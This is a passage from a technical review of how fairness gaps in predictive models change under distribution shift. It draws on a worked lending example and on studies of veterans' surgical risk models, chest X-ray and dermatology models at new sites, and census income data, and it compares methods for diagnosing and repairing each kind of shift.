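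Hulcelle and colleagues trained a model on Californian census records to predict home ownership and applied it to other states. Harmful drift was confined to small regions, often covering only about ten households, and only three in Florida. Changes that small would barely affect an average over whole features, but they also can't be reliably distinguished from chance. Hulcelle and colleagues give good reasons to ask where drift occurs, but their experiment doesn't show that their method predicts the size of a fairness gap.

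### How a lender can use a drift score

A drift score is most useful as a reason to look more closely. Liu argues that audits should follow changes in the market instead of the calendar, and notes that current rules don't require this. New York City requires an audit of hiring tools every year. Colorado's 2024 act called for assessments every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification to the system, but a 2026 act dropped them. Neither schedule includes an extra review for when the applicants change but the system doesn't. A drift score can signal that one is needed, but a low score doesn't prove that a system is fair, since A's concept shift produces a score of zero while 55 per cent of its borrowers default.

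With further assumptions, a lender can also use the amount of drift to calculate an upper limit on the gap. Chen and colleagues give such limits for base-rate and covariate shift, and the method in *From Fragile to Certified* searches for the largest gap possible when the distribution shifts by up to a given distance. The assumed type of shift matters as much as the amount. Asiaee and Aryan proved that a pure base-rate shift can't change an equalized-odds gap, though it can change a selection-rate gap.

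For demographic parity, *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses a simpler measure of drift, which is how far a model's average prediction moves within each group. The later gap can't exceed the earlier gap plus the two groups' movements. If the lender records the direction of each change, it can calculate the new gap exactly, as the earlier gap (A's average prediction minus B's) plus A's change minus B's change. The lender has these averages on the day of the decisions, so if it is concerned about selection rates, it doesn't need to infer the gap from a distance between features.

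Gaps in PPV and error rates are harder to measure because they depend on outcomes that may take years to arrive. A reliable forecast from drift would be most valuable for these gaps, but here the forecast also depends most on the unverified assumption that applicants in each band still repay as often as before. When A's score rises, the lender's next steps are to see which bands have grown and to check the earliest repayments from A's new borrowers.

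## What has happened to fairness gaps in medical and income models over time and across sites?

The amount of drift is a poor guide to the fairness gap, so the best evidence comes from repeatedly measuring the gap on real people. In the two cases already discussed, gaps grew at the Portuguese employment service, and a gap shrank in Cook County's property tax while the old values stayed in force. Medical records and census surveys cover more people, and one study using them spans a decade.

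### Ten years of operations on veterans

In 2022 Davis, Walsh and Matheny called fairness drift an open question for hospitals. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for it in 1,739,666 operations at facilities of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They used the 172,345 operations from 2013 to build three models, which predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models are random forests, which combine many decision trees. Their inputs are much the same as those of a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons and do not include race. The researchers applied the models to operations from 2014 to 2023 and measured the results every quarter by race and sex.

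The positive decision here is a warning that a patient is at high risk. Each model has one threshold for everybody, which for pneumonia is a predicted risk of 3.7 per cent. On a held-out fifth of the 2013 operations, the models started with these gaps:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap (women − men) | TPR gap (women − men) | Accuracy gap (Black − White) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.776 | +0.125 | +0.086 | +0.020 |
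| Readmission | 0.680 | +0.096 | −0.138 | −0.005 |
| Pneumonia | 0.808 | +0.090 | −0.179 | +0.013 |

(Chance could explain the TPR gap for death, because the held-out data probably include fewer than 30 women who died. It could also explain the racial gap for readmission.)

The model's higher accuracy for women may come with more missed cases of pneumonia. Only 2.3 per cent of patients got pneumonia, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how many of the other 97.7 per cent correctly get no warning. Women have fewer complications than men. If their predicted risks are also lower, fewer of them reach the shared threshold, so fewer women get a false warning, but the model also misses more of the women who get pneumonia.

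### Gaps that widened, held steady or narrowed

Accuracy and calibration got worse in all three models over the decade, but the gaps did not all move the same way.

The gaps in accuracy and specificity (1 − FPR) between women and men widened in every model. Women started ahead on both measures, so men fell further behind. Davis and colleagues treat women as the disadvantaged group, so in this case the drift worked against the advantaged group.

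The racial gap in accuracy widened for the pneumonia model. Accuracy fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients. Since Black patients had started 1.3 points ahead, the gap must have closed and reversed before growing beyond its original size. For the readmission model, accuracy fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the racial gap stayed stable, although this model deteriorated more overall than the other two.

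Davis and colleagues measured calibration with an index of how far predicted risks are from actual ones. In the pneumonia model, the calibration gap between men and women narrowed because calibration got worse for men. It stayed stable for women, who may have had slightly worse calibration at the start. The calibration gap between the sexes also narrowed in the death model.

Davis and colleagues did not test which kind of shift caused these trends, but their patient data suggest one explanation. The share of patients with recorded kidney failure rose from 11.5 per cent in 2013 to 14.6 per cent over the following decade, and the share with complicated high blood pressure rose from 5.9 to 10.5 per cent. Readmissions fell over the same period, from 9.3 per cent in 2013 to 7.3 per cent in 2023. A model that learned in 2013 how strongly such diagnoses predicted readmission would flag more and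 more patients who are not readmitted. That would explain why the readmission model's TPR rose while its accuracy fell. Part of the change could be concept shift, if doctors had become more thorough at recording diagnoses.

The trend in accuracy by sex is the most reliable result. The study tracked nine main measures for three outcomes and two comparisons, or 54 trends for the original models. With a cut-off of p < 0.01, chance would produce fewer than one significant trend on average, so chance is unlikely to explain the same widening in all three models. Trends in TPR for women are much less certain, because there were probably fewer than 40 deaths among women each quarter, from about 3,700 operations.

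The pooled figures also slightly understate the decline, because women's share of operations rose from 7.6 to 11.5 per cent. The death model was 12.5 points more accurate for women, so this change alone would have raised its overall accuracy by about half a point.

### What updating the models did

Davis and colleagues also tested what would happen if a hospital system kept the models up to date. A program monitored calibration for all patients combined and flagged when it worsened. A statistical test then selected the mildest correction that would help. The options ranged from leaving the scores unchanged, to shifting them all by a constant, to adjusting them with a flexible curve. Over the ten years, the program recalibrated the death model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times. Eight of these twelve corrections came in 2014, soon after training, or in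 2020, when the pandemic disrupted surgery.

| Gap | Model | Without updating | With updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Black − White | Readmission | Stable | Stable |
| Accuracy, Black − White | Pneumonia | Widened | Still widened, though both groups improved |
| Accuracy, women − men | Readmission | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
| Accuracy, women − men | Death | Widened | Widened less |
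| Accuracy, women − men | Pneumonia | Widened | No detectable effect |
| Calibration, women − men | Pneumonia | Narrowed | Opened again |

Davis and colleagues tested whether updating reduced the pneumonia model's accuracy gap between the sexes and found no such effect (p = 0.73 to 0.75), but in their discussion they credit updating with reducing it.

Recalibrating the readmission model restored its overall accuracy but lowered its TPR below the original 0.694, so the updated model missed more of the patients who would return to hospital. This kind of recalibration applies the same formula to every patient's score and usually leaves patients in the same order of risk, so it affects warnings in the same way as moving the shared threshold. Raising that threshold reduces the number of correct warnings as well as false ones.

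None of the alarms or corrections accounted for fairness. The American College of Surgeons retrains its quality-benchmarking model twice a year, but according to Davis and colleagues, it has not considered fairness when scheduling or evaluating updates either. In July 2026, Roy and colleagues wrote that little work had applied sequential tests such as CUSUM to the fairness of clinical AI, and they called their own monitor an initial probe.

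### Why the larger group steers a shared update

The cohort contains 1,580,989 operations on men and 158,677 on women, a ratio of about ten to one. The lending example shows how a ratio like this affects a correction that treats everyone as one population.

Suppose the lender has 3,000 applicants from group B and 300 from group A, with each group split evenly across three bands, so the middle band holds 1,000 people from B and 100 from A. Both groups used to have a 50 per cent chance of repaying in this band. Now the chance falls to 40 per cent in one group only, and the lender resets the band's score to the pooled repayment rate. Each error in the table is the new score minus the group's true chance of repaying.

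| Group whose chance fell to 0.40 | New score for the band | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.409 | −0.091 | +0.009 |
| A | 0.491 | +0.091 | −0.009 |

Whichever group drifted, the smaller one ends up with ten times the error. The reason is that a shared correction removes the average error, and the larger group dominates the average. If the errors before the update are e_A and e_B, and the groups make up shares w_A and w_B of the band, then

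A's remaining error = w_B × (e_A − e_B)

B's remaining error = −w_A × (e_A − e_B).

The difference between the two errors is the same before and after the update. The correction only determines how that difference is split between the groups, and most of it falls on the smaller group.

When B drifts, A can lose loans although nothing about A has changed. If the lender approves everyone with at least a 45 per cent chance of repaying, it now rejects the whole middle band, whose new score is 0.409, and A's approvals fall from 200 to 100. When A drifts, the pooled repayment rate moves by less than a percentage point, so the lender may never notice that it should update.

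The veterans' data show a milder version of the first case. The pneumonia model's calibration had worsened among men but not among women, and this drift had been closing the gap between them. Updating the model helped men more than women, which restored the gap.

### X-ray models at other hospitals

A model's data can also change all at once, when a hospital adopts a model that another hospital developed. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six public collections of chest X-rays. It is the journal version of the paper that split a gap into the two groups' changes. The collections differ, for example, in the share of images with a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung.

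| Collection | Place | Images | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 3.4% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 8.7% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 4.7% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | 28.4% |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 0.3% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 0.7% |

The researchers trained 3,456 models on the Boston images to detect a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart, or no abnormality ("no finding"). They considered a model fair if the risk of underdiagnosis was equal across groups defined by age, race, sex, and race and sex combined. For the three diseases, they measured this risk as the share of ill patients whom the model missed, and for "no finding" as the share of ill patients whom it declared healthy.

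Ordinary models had fairness gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups when tested on data from the same source as their training data. Several training methods designed for fairness closed such gaps with little loss of overall performance, although the fairer models tended to have larger calibration gaps when predicting "no finding".

Reductions in fairness gaps often did not carry over to other sites. Yang and colleagues compared models' gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere for each of the 16 combinations of task and demographic grouping. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation was 0.98. But in five combinations it was negative, so choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston would tend to give a larger gap elsewhere. In three more it was positive but below 0.5. Overall performance carried over much more reliably, with high correlations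 throughout.

Moving a model the other way, from Stanford to Boston, raised its chance of wrongly declaring an ill patient healthy by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. The gap between women and men grew from 0.1 points, which was too small to be significant, to 3.2 points.

A shift in base rates alone would not have changed the gaps, because it leaves TPR and FPR unchanged when the decision rule stays the same. Yang and colleagues found that both the images and the disease rates differed between collections. They also chose the decision threshold separately for each dataset. If that included the new hospitals, some of the change in the gaps comes from the new thresholds rather than the patients.

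#### Which models transferred best

A developer usually has no data from the hospitals that will later use a model, so Yang and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing a model using only the developer's own data. They compared each choice with the model that turned out to be fairest at the new site, over 42 combinations of new collection, task and demographic grouping. Choosing the model whose internal representation of an X-ray contained the least information about the patient's age, race or sex worked better on average than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap in the developer's data. DANN did best among the training methods. It trains a second network to predict the patient's group from that representation, and trains the model to make that prediction fail.

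A plausible reason is that models can use demographic traits as shortcuts to a diagnosis. If enlarged hearts are common among old patients in Boston, a model can diagnose them partly from signs of age. At a hospital where age and heart size are related differently, this shortcut leads to errors, more for some age groups than for others. Yang and colleagues add that some demographic factors do cause disease, and that removing those from a model would be a mistake.

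The statistical support is weaker than it looks. The reported p-values for these comparisons are as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but a rank test on 42 pairs of results cannot go below about 10⁻²⁴. They probably come from treating 1,000 random resamplings of the same results as separate observations. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so every result about race depends on a single new site.

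Later work has given more support to the finding that models lose performance overall than to the finding that the loss differs between groups. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review from October 2025, found that models lost up to 24 per cent of their specificity at new sites, while sensitivity stayed above 85 per cent in most tests. These figures combine all patients, and a fall in specificity could leave a fairness gap unchanged, just as the veterans' readmission model lost accuracy while its gap by race stayed the same.

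### Skin conditions and age

Schrouff and colleagues describe one model in more detail. It predicts skin conditions from photographs, age and sex. They trained it on 12,024 adult cases from a remote dermatology service in two American states, then applied it to 1,843 cases from a similar service in Colombia and to 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. A prediction counts as correct if the right category is among the model's top three.

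| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Largest gap | 1.1 points | 12.9 points | 21.3 points |

In the United States, the model's accuracy was almost the same across age groups. At the new sites it fell for nearly everyone, but far more for the old than for the young. *Maintaining fairness across distribution shift* (Schrouff, 2022), a summary of the first version of the paper, reports an age gap of about 16 to 21 per cent at these sites. The lower figure matches Colombia if the 544 children in the data count as a group. The model was right for 85.3 per cent of them, better than for any adult group there, although it had trained only on adults.

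Other gaps changed little between sites. Accuracy for men and women differed by about one point in the United States and Colombia, and by about two in Australia and New Zealand. The largest difference between skin types was 6 points in the United States and 5.5 in Colombia, though only 53 American and 131 Colombian cases had the darkest types. A model's gap between age groups can therefore widen at a new site while its gap between men and women stays about the same.

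The Colombian patients were older, had a different mix of conditions and sent different photographs. Older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a common benign growth, typically sent five pictures instead of three. The mix of conditions cannot fully explain the changed age patterns, because they also changed within individual conditions. In Australia and New Zealand, accuracy for moles fell with age, and the largest gap between age groups was 39 points, compared with 24 at the home site. For seborrhoeic keratosis, accuracy rose with age, and the gap was 32 points instead of 4. Some of these subgroups are small, but the opposite trends in the two conditions suggest that the model is not simply worse for old people.

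Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) later studied a dermatology model's move from remote consultations to photographs that patients or clinicians took. Their title, *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, suggests adjusting for the mix of conditions. That should help wherever the mix is the main difference, but it could not have closed the whole age gap in Schrouff's data.

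### A correction that failed on another ward

Schrouff and colleagues' other experiment was within one Boston hospital system. The model predicts whether a patient will stay longer than three days, using data from the first 24 hours of intensive care. They developed it on 17,641 patients from general intensive care units and applied it to 10,442 patients from cardiac units.

Before any correction, the accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 percentage points in both the general and the cardiac units. However, patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse-served in the general units and among the better-served in the cardiac ones, a change that comparing only the size of the gaps would miss. The gap between men and women grew from 1 to 2.7 points.

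The researchers then adjusted the predictions to give every age group equal TPR and FPR in the general units.

| Age gap | General units, before | General units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7% | 0.8% | about 7% | 11.4% |
| Equalized odds | about 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The correction nearly eliminated the equalized-odds gap in the general units, where it was fitted, but tripled the gap in the cardiac units. A similar correction for demographic parity reduced the parity gap to 0.00001 in the general units and slightly increased it in the cardiac units. This probably happened for the same reason that the lender's lottery overshot. A fixed correction keeps compensating a group for its disadvantage in the old data, even if that group is already ahead in the new data.

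Fairness gaps in newer models that read clinical text also vary between datasets. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) compared four models on two collections of patient records. A small Llama model adapted to the task had a selection-rate gap of 0.02 against Hispanic patients in one collection. In the other, a public Boston dataset, the gap against Asian patients was 0.31. A hospital therefore could not take the small gap in the first collection as evidence about its own patients, though the comparison doesn't measure drift because the two gaps involve different groups.

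### Incomes across years and states

The Adult census records, which more than 300 papers on fairness have used, have the same problem as the veterans' data. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, but in 1994, 88 per cent of Black Americans and 89 per cent of women earned less than that. Ding and colleagues found that a standard model is right for 85 per cent of people overall, but for 91 per cent of Black people and 93 per cent of women, because "no" is usually the right answer for these groups.

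Ding and colleagues built larger datasets from later surveys, covering every state and the years 2014 to 2018. In national models trained on 2014 data, the selection-rate gap by race stayed stable through 2018, and models they had corrected for demographic parity continued to satisfy it. But when a model was applied to a different state, its accuracy and its gap could each rise or fall, and a model that satisfied parity in its home state could violate it in another.

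The contrast fits what Chen and colleagues found in the same data source. The characteristics that determine a fixed model's selection rates hardly changed within states over four years but differed much more between states, most of all in racial composition. A correction for selection rates can therefore work for years in one state but fail as soon as the model is used in another.

Chen and colleagues therefore treat the difference between states as covariate shift and the change over time as base-rate shift. But concept shift over time would look the same in their test. The $50,000 line stays fixed while wages rise, so each year more people with the same job, hours and schooling cross it. If that was the main change, the guarantee that equalized odds will survive does not apply. (They give the size of their data as 1,599,229 records. Ding and colleagues report exactly that number for 2018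 alone, so the five years together probably contain several times as many.)

Chen and colleagues also used census data to illustrate how accuracy can fall over time while the selection-rate gap grows, plotting models that they trained on one state's 2014 data and reused there in 2018. This need not contradict the stable national gap that Ding and colleagues found between White and Black people, since Chen and colleagues compared men with women. A national gap can also stay stable while gaps grow in some states and shrink in others.

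Over a longer period, newer data have not brought smaller gaps by themselves. Ding and colleagues trained the same type of model on records from 1994 and from 2018:

| Year | TPR, White | TPR, Black | Gap (White − Black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 58.0% | 46.5% | 11.5 points |
| 2018 | 66.5% | 51.7% | 14.8 points |

High earners in both groups were more likely to be predicted correctly in 2018 than in 1994, but the improvement was larger for White high earners. This comparison involves two models and two surveys, so it doesn't show drift in a deployed model. Earning more than $50,000 also meant something different by 2018, when 37 per cent of people in the data did so, up from about a quarter in 1994. A lender who retrains a model on newer records to reduce a gap could still widen it.

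In John's credit models, the racial gap in true positive rate varied between 0.01 and 0.08 and changed most during the simulated recession of 2020 and 2021. Recalibrating by group lowered the selection-rate gap by an average of 0.026 without affecting how well the models ranked borrowers. The largest racial gap in selection rates was only 0.03, so that average probably includes wider gaps on other attributes, such as age or income.

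## How can the cause of a gap be found, and what repair does each cause call for?

A correction that suits one kind of drift can do harm when the drift is of another kind, so a lender should find out what has changed before it changes its rule. Suppose both of the earlier changes happen to group A at once. Half of its applicants are now in the low band, 30 per cent in the middle and 20 per cent in the high, and the chances of repaying in those bands have fallen to 10, 30 and 60 per cent. Group B has not changed. A's overall error rate rises from 0.30 to 0.34, which creates a gap of four points between the groups.

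### Changing one thing at a time

To separate the two causes, the lender can change one at a time and recalculate A's error rate after each step:

1. With the old mix of applicants and the old repayment rates, it is 0.30.
2. With the new mix and the old repayment rates, it is 0.29.
3. With the new mix and the new repayment rates, it is 0.34.

By this calculation, the new mix lowered the error rate by one point and the new repayment rates raised it by five. But it would be equally valid for the lender to change the repayment rates first in the calculation, and that would give different amounts for the two effects.

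| Order | Effect of the new mix | Effect of the new repayment rates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix first | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Repayment rates first | −0.06 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Average of both orders | −0.035 | +0.075 | +0.04 |

At the new repayment rates, the lender misjudges 10 per cent of A's low band, 70 per cent of its middle band and 40 per cent of its high band. Moving applicants into the low band therefore prevents more errors than it did at the old rates. Since neither order is more correct, the usual solution is to average each factor's effect over all possible orders. This average is called the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players.

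For some measures, the order makes no difference. In either order, the new mix accounts for all of the 0.167 fall in A's selection rate and for 0.03 of the 0.23 fall in A's PPV. If B had changed too, the lender would repeat the calculation for B and subtract B's effects from A's, because each group's results depend only on its own data.

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) developed the general method. They split the data's distribution into factors, one for each variable given its direct causes, and treat the factors as players in a cooperative game. For every set of factors, they estimate how well the model would perform if only those factors had changed.

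No data exist in which only the mix of applicants changed, so analysts reweight the old data to match the new mix. With the earlier weights of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 for the three bands, A's old error rates of 20, 50 and 20 per cent average 29 per cent, as in step 2. When there are many features, Zhang and colleagues find the weights by training a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If there are as many old records as new ones and the classifier gives a record a 60 per cent chance of being new, its weight is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

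The method assumes that the analyst knows which variables cause which and has recorded all of them. It also assumes that the factors can change independently and that the new data contains no kinds of people who were absent from the old data. The number of sets of factors doubles with each extra factor, so with many factors the researchers have to approximate.

### Why the direction of causation matters

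The data alone don't show how to split the distribution into factors. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts Y as φ times X. In one version of the example, X causes Y and the average of X moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other, Y causes X and the average of Y moves by the same amount. The model's squared error changes by

(1 − φ)² × (μ₂² − μ₁²)

in both versions, although the cause is X in one and Y in the other.

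The lender can make the same mistake. After a pure base-rate shift from 0.50 to 0.40, A's selection rate falls by 0.04 and its error rate rises by 0.033. If the lender splits these changes between the mix of bands and the repayment rate within each band, the mix accounts for the whole fall in the selection rate, and the repayment rates account for slightly more than the whole rise in the error rate. The arithmetic is correct, but the lender would think it had two problems when only the share of repayers had changed.

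Singh and colleagues use causal graphs, which draw an arrow from each cause to its effects, to decide which features a model can still rely on. In their flu example, age group and exposure to the virus cause flu, and flu causes a high temperature. Sites differ in how well they measure temperature and in the ages of their patients. A model that leaves out temperature remains accurate at other sites, because the chance of flu given age and exposure is the same everywhere. In a simulation with a large shift, however, leaving out temperature increased the violation of equalized odds. The researchers had to add a fairness constraint during training to get a model that was both accurate and fair.

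They also tested the approach on about 24,000 intensive-care patients, predicting acute kidney injury. They split the patients at random into a training set and a target set, reduced women's share of the training set from 40 to 25 per cent, and deleted the result of one blood test from half of the target records. Models that left out this blood test predicted better on the target set than models that used every feature. Adding the fairness constraint then cut the fairness violation between the sexes by 47 per cent and reduced predictive performance by 0.8 per cent.

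The method requires a correct graph, and most of its conditions can't be tested without outcomes from the new site. It also excludes shifts in the direct causes of the outcome. The lender's only feature is the band, so if the band causes repayment and its distribution has changed within A, no usable feature remains and the algorithm correctly returns no solution.

### Explaining a change in approvals

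Because outcomes arrive late, a method that needs only applications is useful. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains changes in a model's average prediction, such as a bank's approval rate. The method starts from a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. It attributes the change in the average to changes in the share of people who answer yes to each question, among those who reach it.

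A tree for the lender would first separate applicants in the low band from the rest, then split the rest into the middle and high bands. After A's covariate shift, the low band's share of A's applicants rises from 33 to 50 per cent, and the middle band's share of the rest rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The lender approves applicants in both upper bands, so the method attributes the whole fall in approvals to the growth of the low band.

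For models that combine many trees, the researchers analyse each tree and keep the one that leaves the smallest share of the change unexplained. In one test, the predicted rate of malignant breast tumours was 25 percentage points lower in later cases than in those from January 1989. The worst tree left 31 per cent of that fall unexplained, while the best left 0.4 per cent and attributed most of the fall to a single cell feature. For neural networks, they train a separate tree to imitate the network. Across 250 changes of state or year in American census data, the unexplained share averaged less than 6 per cent for every type of model.

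A nearly complete explanation can still miss the cause. A tree with different questions might divide the same change differently, and no tree would show that a large employer had closed. Bewley and colleagues studied whole populations, but a lender could run the method once for each group. It would explain a gap in selection rates but not one in TPR or PPV, because it doesn't use outcomes.

### Comparing people with the same score

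Once outcomes arrive, a regression can help to separate a change in people from a change in what their characteristics predict. Wan and colleagues used one for the Portuguese employment service, on people whom the model had judged unlikely to stay unemployed:

wrong prediction = a + b × group + c × pandemic + d × (group × pandemic) + e × risk score.

The first two terms after the constant allow for differences that existed before the pandemic and for the general rise in errors. The coefficient d is the extra rise in errors in one group, among people with the same risk score. For the lender, a similar comparison among borrowers would show that repayment in A fell by 20 points within each approved band. A's PPV fell by 23 points, so the other 3 points come from the mix.

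Wan and colleagues say that the score controls for changes in the mix "to a large extent if not completely", but people can have the same score for different reasons. If more of those with a score of 0.3 now come from hotels, the change in their occupations will also show up in d. The regression also assumes that the score has the same straight-line relation to errors in every group and period, and it can't rule out a base-rate shift.

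### When no single label fits

The adjusted comparisons that Pfohl and colleagues recommend can identify the cause of a gap when only one kind of shift is present. Adjusting for characteristics removes a gap caused by covariate shift alone. Adjusting for the outcome removes a gap caused by base-rate shift alone, as long as the model ignores group membership.

After A's mixed change, neither adjustment reproduces A's actual error rate of 0.34. With A's mix of bands, B's error rate would be 0.29, so A does five points worse than expected. With A's base rate of 0.26, B's error rate would be 0.38, so A does four points better than expected. A lender would therefore reach opposite conclusions about how well its rule serves A, depending on which kind of pure shift it assumed. Reporting the effect of each factor, as in the step-by-step calculation, is more informative than classifying the change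 as one kind of shift.

Adjusting for characteristics can also seem to explain a gap that has another cause. Pfohl and colleagues point out that this happens when the groups hardly overlap, because a person's group can then be inferred from their characteristics. If applicants' postcodes almost perfectly separate A from B, for example, a lender could mistake a change in how A's members repay for a change in who applies.

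### Repairing a base-rate shift

After a pure base-rate shift, equalized odds needs no repair. For demographic parity, Asiaee and Aryan propose an algorithm called TAP-GPPS that uses old outcomes and new applications. With base rates that have moved from 0.50 to 0.40 in A and 0.60 in B, it has four steps:

1. Estimate each group's new base rate from its applications, as described earlier.
2. Correct the scores for the new base rates by adjusting the odds of repayment, as EM does. The factor is 2/3 in A and 3/2 in B, so a middle-band score of 50 per cent becomes 40 per cent in A and 60 per cent in B.
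3. For each of many possible selection rates, find the threshold in each group that produces it.
4. Choose the shared selection rate with the fewest expected errors, using the old TPR and FPR and the new base rates.

Here, any shared rate between 37 and 63 per cent produces the same number of errors. If the lender picks the highest, A keeps its 188 loans, and the lender rejects 24 of B's 100 middle-band applicants by lottery. This closes the gap in selection rates, but B's TPR falls from 0.867 to 0.787 and its FPR from 0.467 to 0.387, so the repair violates equalized odds, which still held after the drift.

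Asiaee and Aryan found the same cost on artificial data in which the two groups swapped base rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | Equalized-odds gap | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
| New thresholds, old scores | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| TAP-GPPS, using EM | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |
| Thresholds tuned on new outcomes | 0.818 | 0.037 | 0.104 | 0.196 |

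New thresholds without score correction did almost as well as the full algorithm, and the difference of 0.003 is well within the variation between runs. This is because the correction changes everyone's score but not the order of applicants within a group, so a given selection rate picks the same people with or without the correction. The correction matters when the lender chooses the shared selection rate, sets interest rates or wants to predict its losses.

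On the Adult data, with base rates of 0.15 and 0.40, the algorithm cut the selection-rate gap from 0.189 to 0.013, while accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.821. With base rates of 0.20 and 0.25, it cut the gap from 0.149 to 0.004, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Most of the 0.149 gap could not have come from the difference in base rates, as shown earlier. Resetting the thresholds still removed nearly all of it, because the lender can see selection rates and equalise them without knowing why they differed.

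The score correction, by contrast, depends on the diagnosis. Suppose group A has actually had a covariate shift, so that its base rate is 0.41 and the old scores are still right. EM would estimate the base rate as 0.143, and the correction would lower the high band's score from 80 to 40 per cent. A lender who approves everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying would then reject all of group A.

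### Repairing a covariate shift

If only the mix of applicants has changed, the repayment rate in each band is still right, but the lender needs a current measure of fairness, which it can get by reweighting old records. With weights of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, A's 150 old repayers count as 123, of whom 93 are in approved bands. This gives the new TPR of 0.756 before any new loan falls due, and the lender can set its thresholds accordingly. Reweighting can also improve a model too simple to fit everyone well, such as a straight line, by making it fit best where most people now are.

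But weights can't replace missing records. If nobody from A's low band used to apply, the lender has no outcomes to count more heavily, and B's outcomes may be a poor substitute, as shown earlier. Even if some did apply, a few old records may get very large weights and make the estimates unstable.

Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, justify a different approach by saying that the usual condition for reliable weights, a finite average weight in the new data, fails even for two normal distributions with equal spread and slightly different means. The condition actually holds in that case. Individual weights have no upper limit, but their average is finite, at 1.28 for a shift of half a standard deviation. The condition does fail if the new data has twice the spread.

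Their alternative treats training as a game. A predictor gives each new person a probability, and an imaginary opponent chooses the outcomes that would make those predictions look worst. The opponent's choices have to match certain averages in the old data, and a penalty discourages unequal TPRs. Before the fairness penalty, the log-odds of each prediction are

(density of old data / density of new data) × (evidence from the characteristics).

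The prediction therefore moves towards 50 per cent where the old data are sparse. A score that would be 20 per cent where the old and new data are equally dense becomes 47 per cent where the new data are ten times as dense. This appropriately reflects the lack of knowledge, but gives the lender no new information about who will repay.

Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on data about reoffending, credit, drug use and heart arrhythmia, each at three strengths of shift. It had the smallest TPR gap in 10 of the 12 tests, and in four of those also matched or beat the best alternative on prediction error. On the drug data with little shift, it started with a large gap, and its results there depended heavily on how accurately the researchers estimated the densities.

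The method assumes that P(Y | X, group) stays fixed and lets the characteristics change differently in each group, so it covers the case where only A has a covariate shift. But the experiments don't isolate that case, because the researchers shifted the whole population along one line.

### Repairing a concept shift

Only outcomes reveal a concept shift, so the lender generally has to collect new repayment data from A. With a hundred new loans in A's middle band, it could estimate the repayment rate to within about nine points of the true 30 per cent, which is enough to rule out the old 50 per cent. To learn about the low band, the lender would have to approve some applicants it now rejects. It should also estimate A's rates separately, because a shared update mostly follows the larger group, as it would have done with the veterans' surgical models.

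Correcting the scores may create another gap, this time in selection rates. If A's score bands have repayment rates of 10, 30 and 60 per cent, a lender who requires at least a 50 per cent chance of repayment would approve only the high band. A's PPV rises from 0.45 to 0.60, and fewer of its borrowers default. But half of those in A who used to get loans no longer do, so A's selection rate falls from 0.667 to 0.333 while B's stays at 0.667.

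Better records can sometimes reduce the problem. If A's members repay less often because their rents have risen, recording rent could turn much of the concept shift into a covariate shift. The lender would still need outcomes to learn how rent affects repayment, but some could come from people in B who pay high rents. If the shift comes from a faulty record, such as a form that has begun to understate A's income, the lender can correct the form or stop using that field, much as Singh and colleagues left out temperature.

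### Guarantees given in advance

Some methods try to make a model safe before drift occurs. Each covers only certain kinds of change, and several don't cover drift that affects one group.

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* presents Shifty, a family of algorithms that guarantee fairness, with high statistical confidence, when some subgroups become more or less common after deployment. In tests on data about university entrance exams and later student success, Shifty's models remained fair under such shifts, unlike those from existing methods. In the lending example, the guarantee would cover a change in the size of group A, but not a change in how A's members repay. It might cover a change in the makeup of A if the lender had defined smaller subgroups, such as young people in A, and only their shares had changed.

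Taturyan and colleagues also protect against changes in group shares, and they control both the gap and the pooled selection rate. Their method trains 30 models on data reweighted to different group shares, then combines them so that the pooled rate stays near a chosen target whatever the shares turn out to be. The guarantee for demographic parity requires everything within each group to stay the same, so it doesn't cover drift in A alone. The equal opportunity version allows base rates to change, but such a change could not affect TPR anyway.

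Taturyan and colleagues trained models on Californians and applied them in 11 other states. Their method kept the pooled selection rate closer to the target than the other methods did. The rate still varied somewhat with the share of White residents, which they attribute to the states differing in more than demographic composition. On the Adult data, their method lost more accuracy than the others did in reaching the smallest selection-rate gaps.

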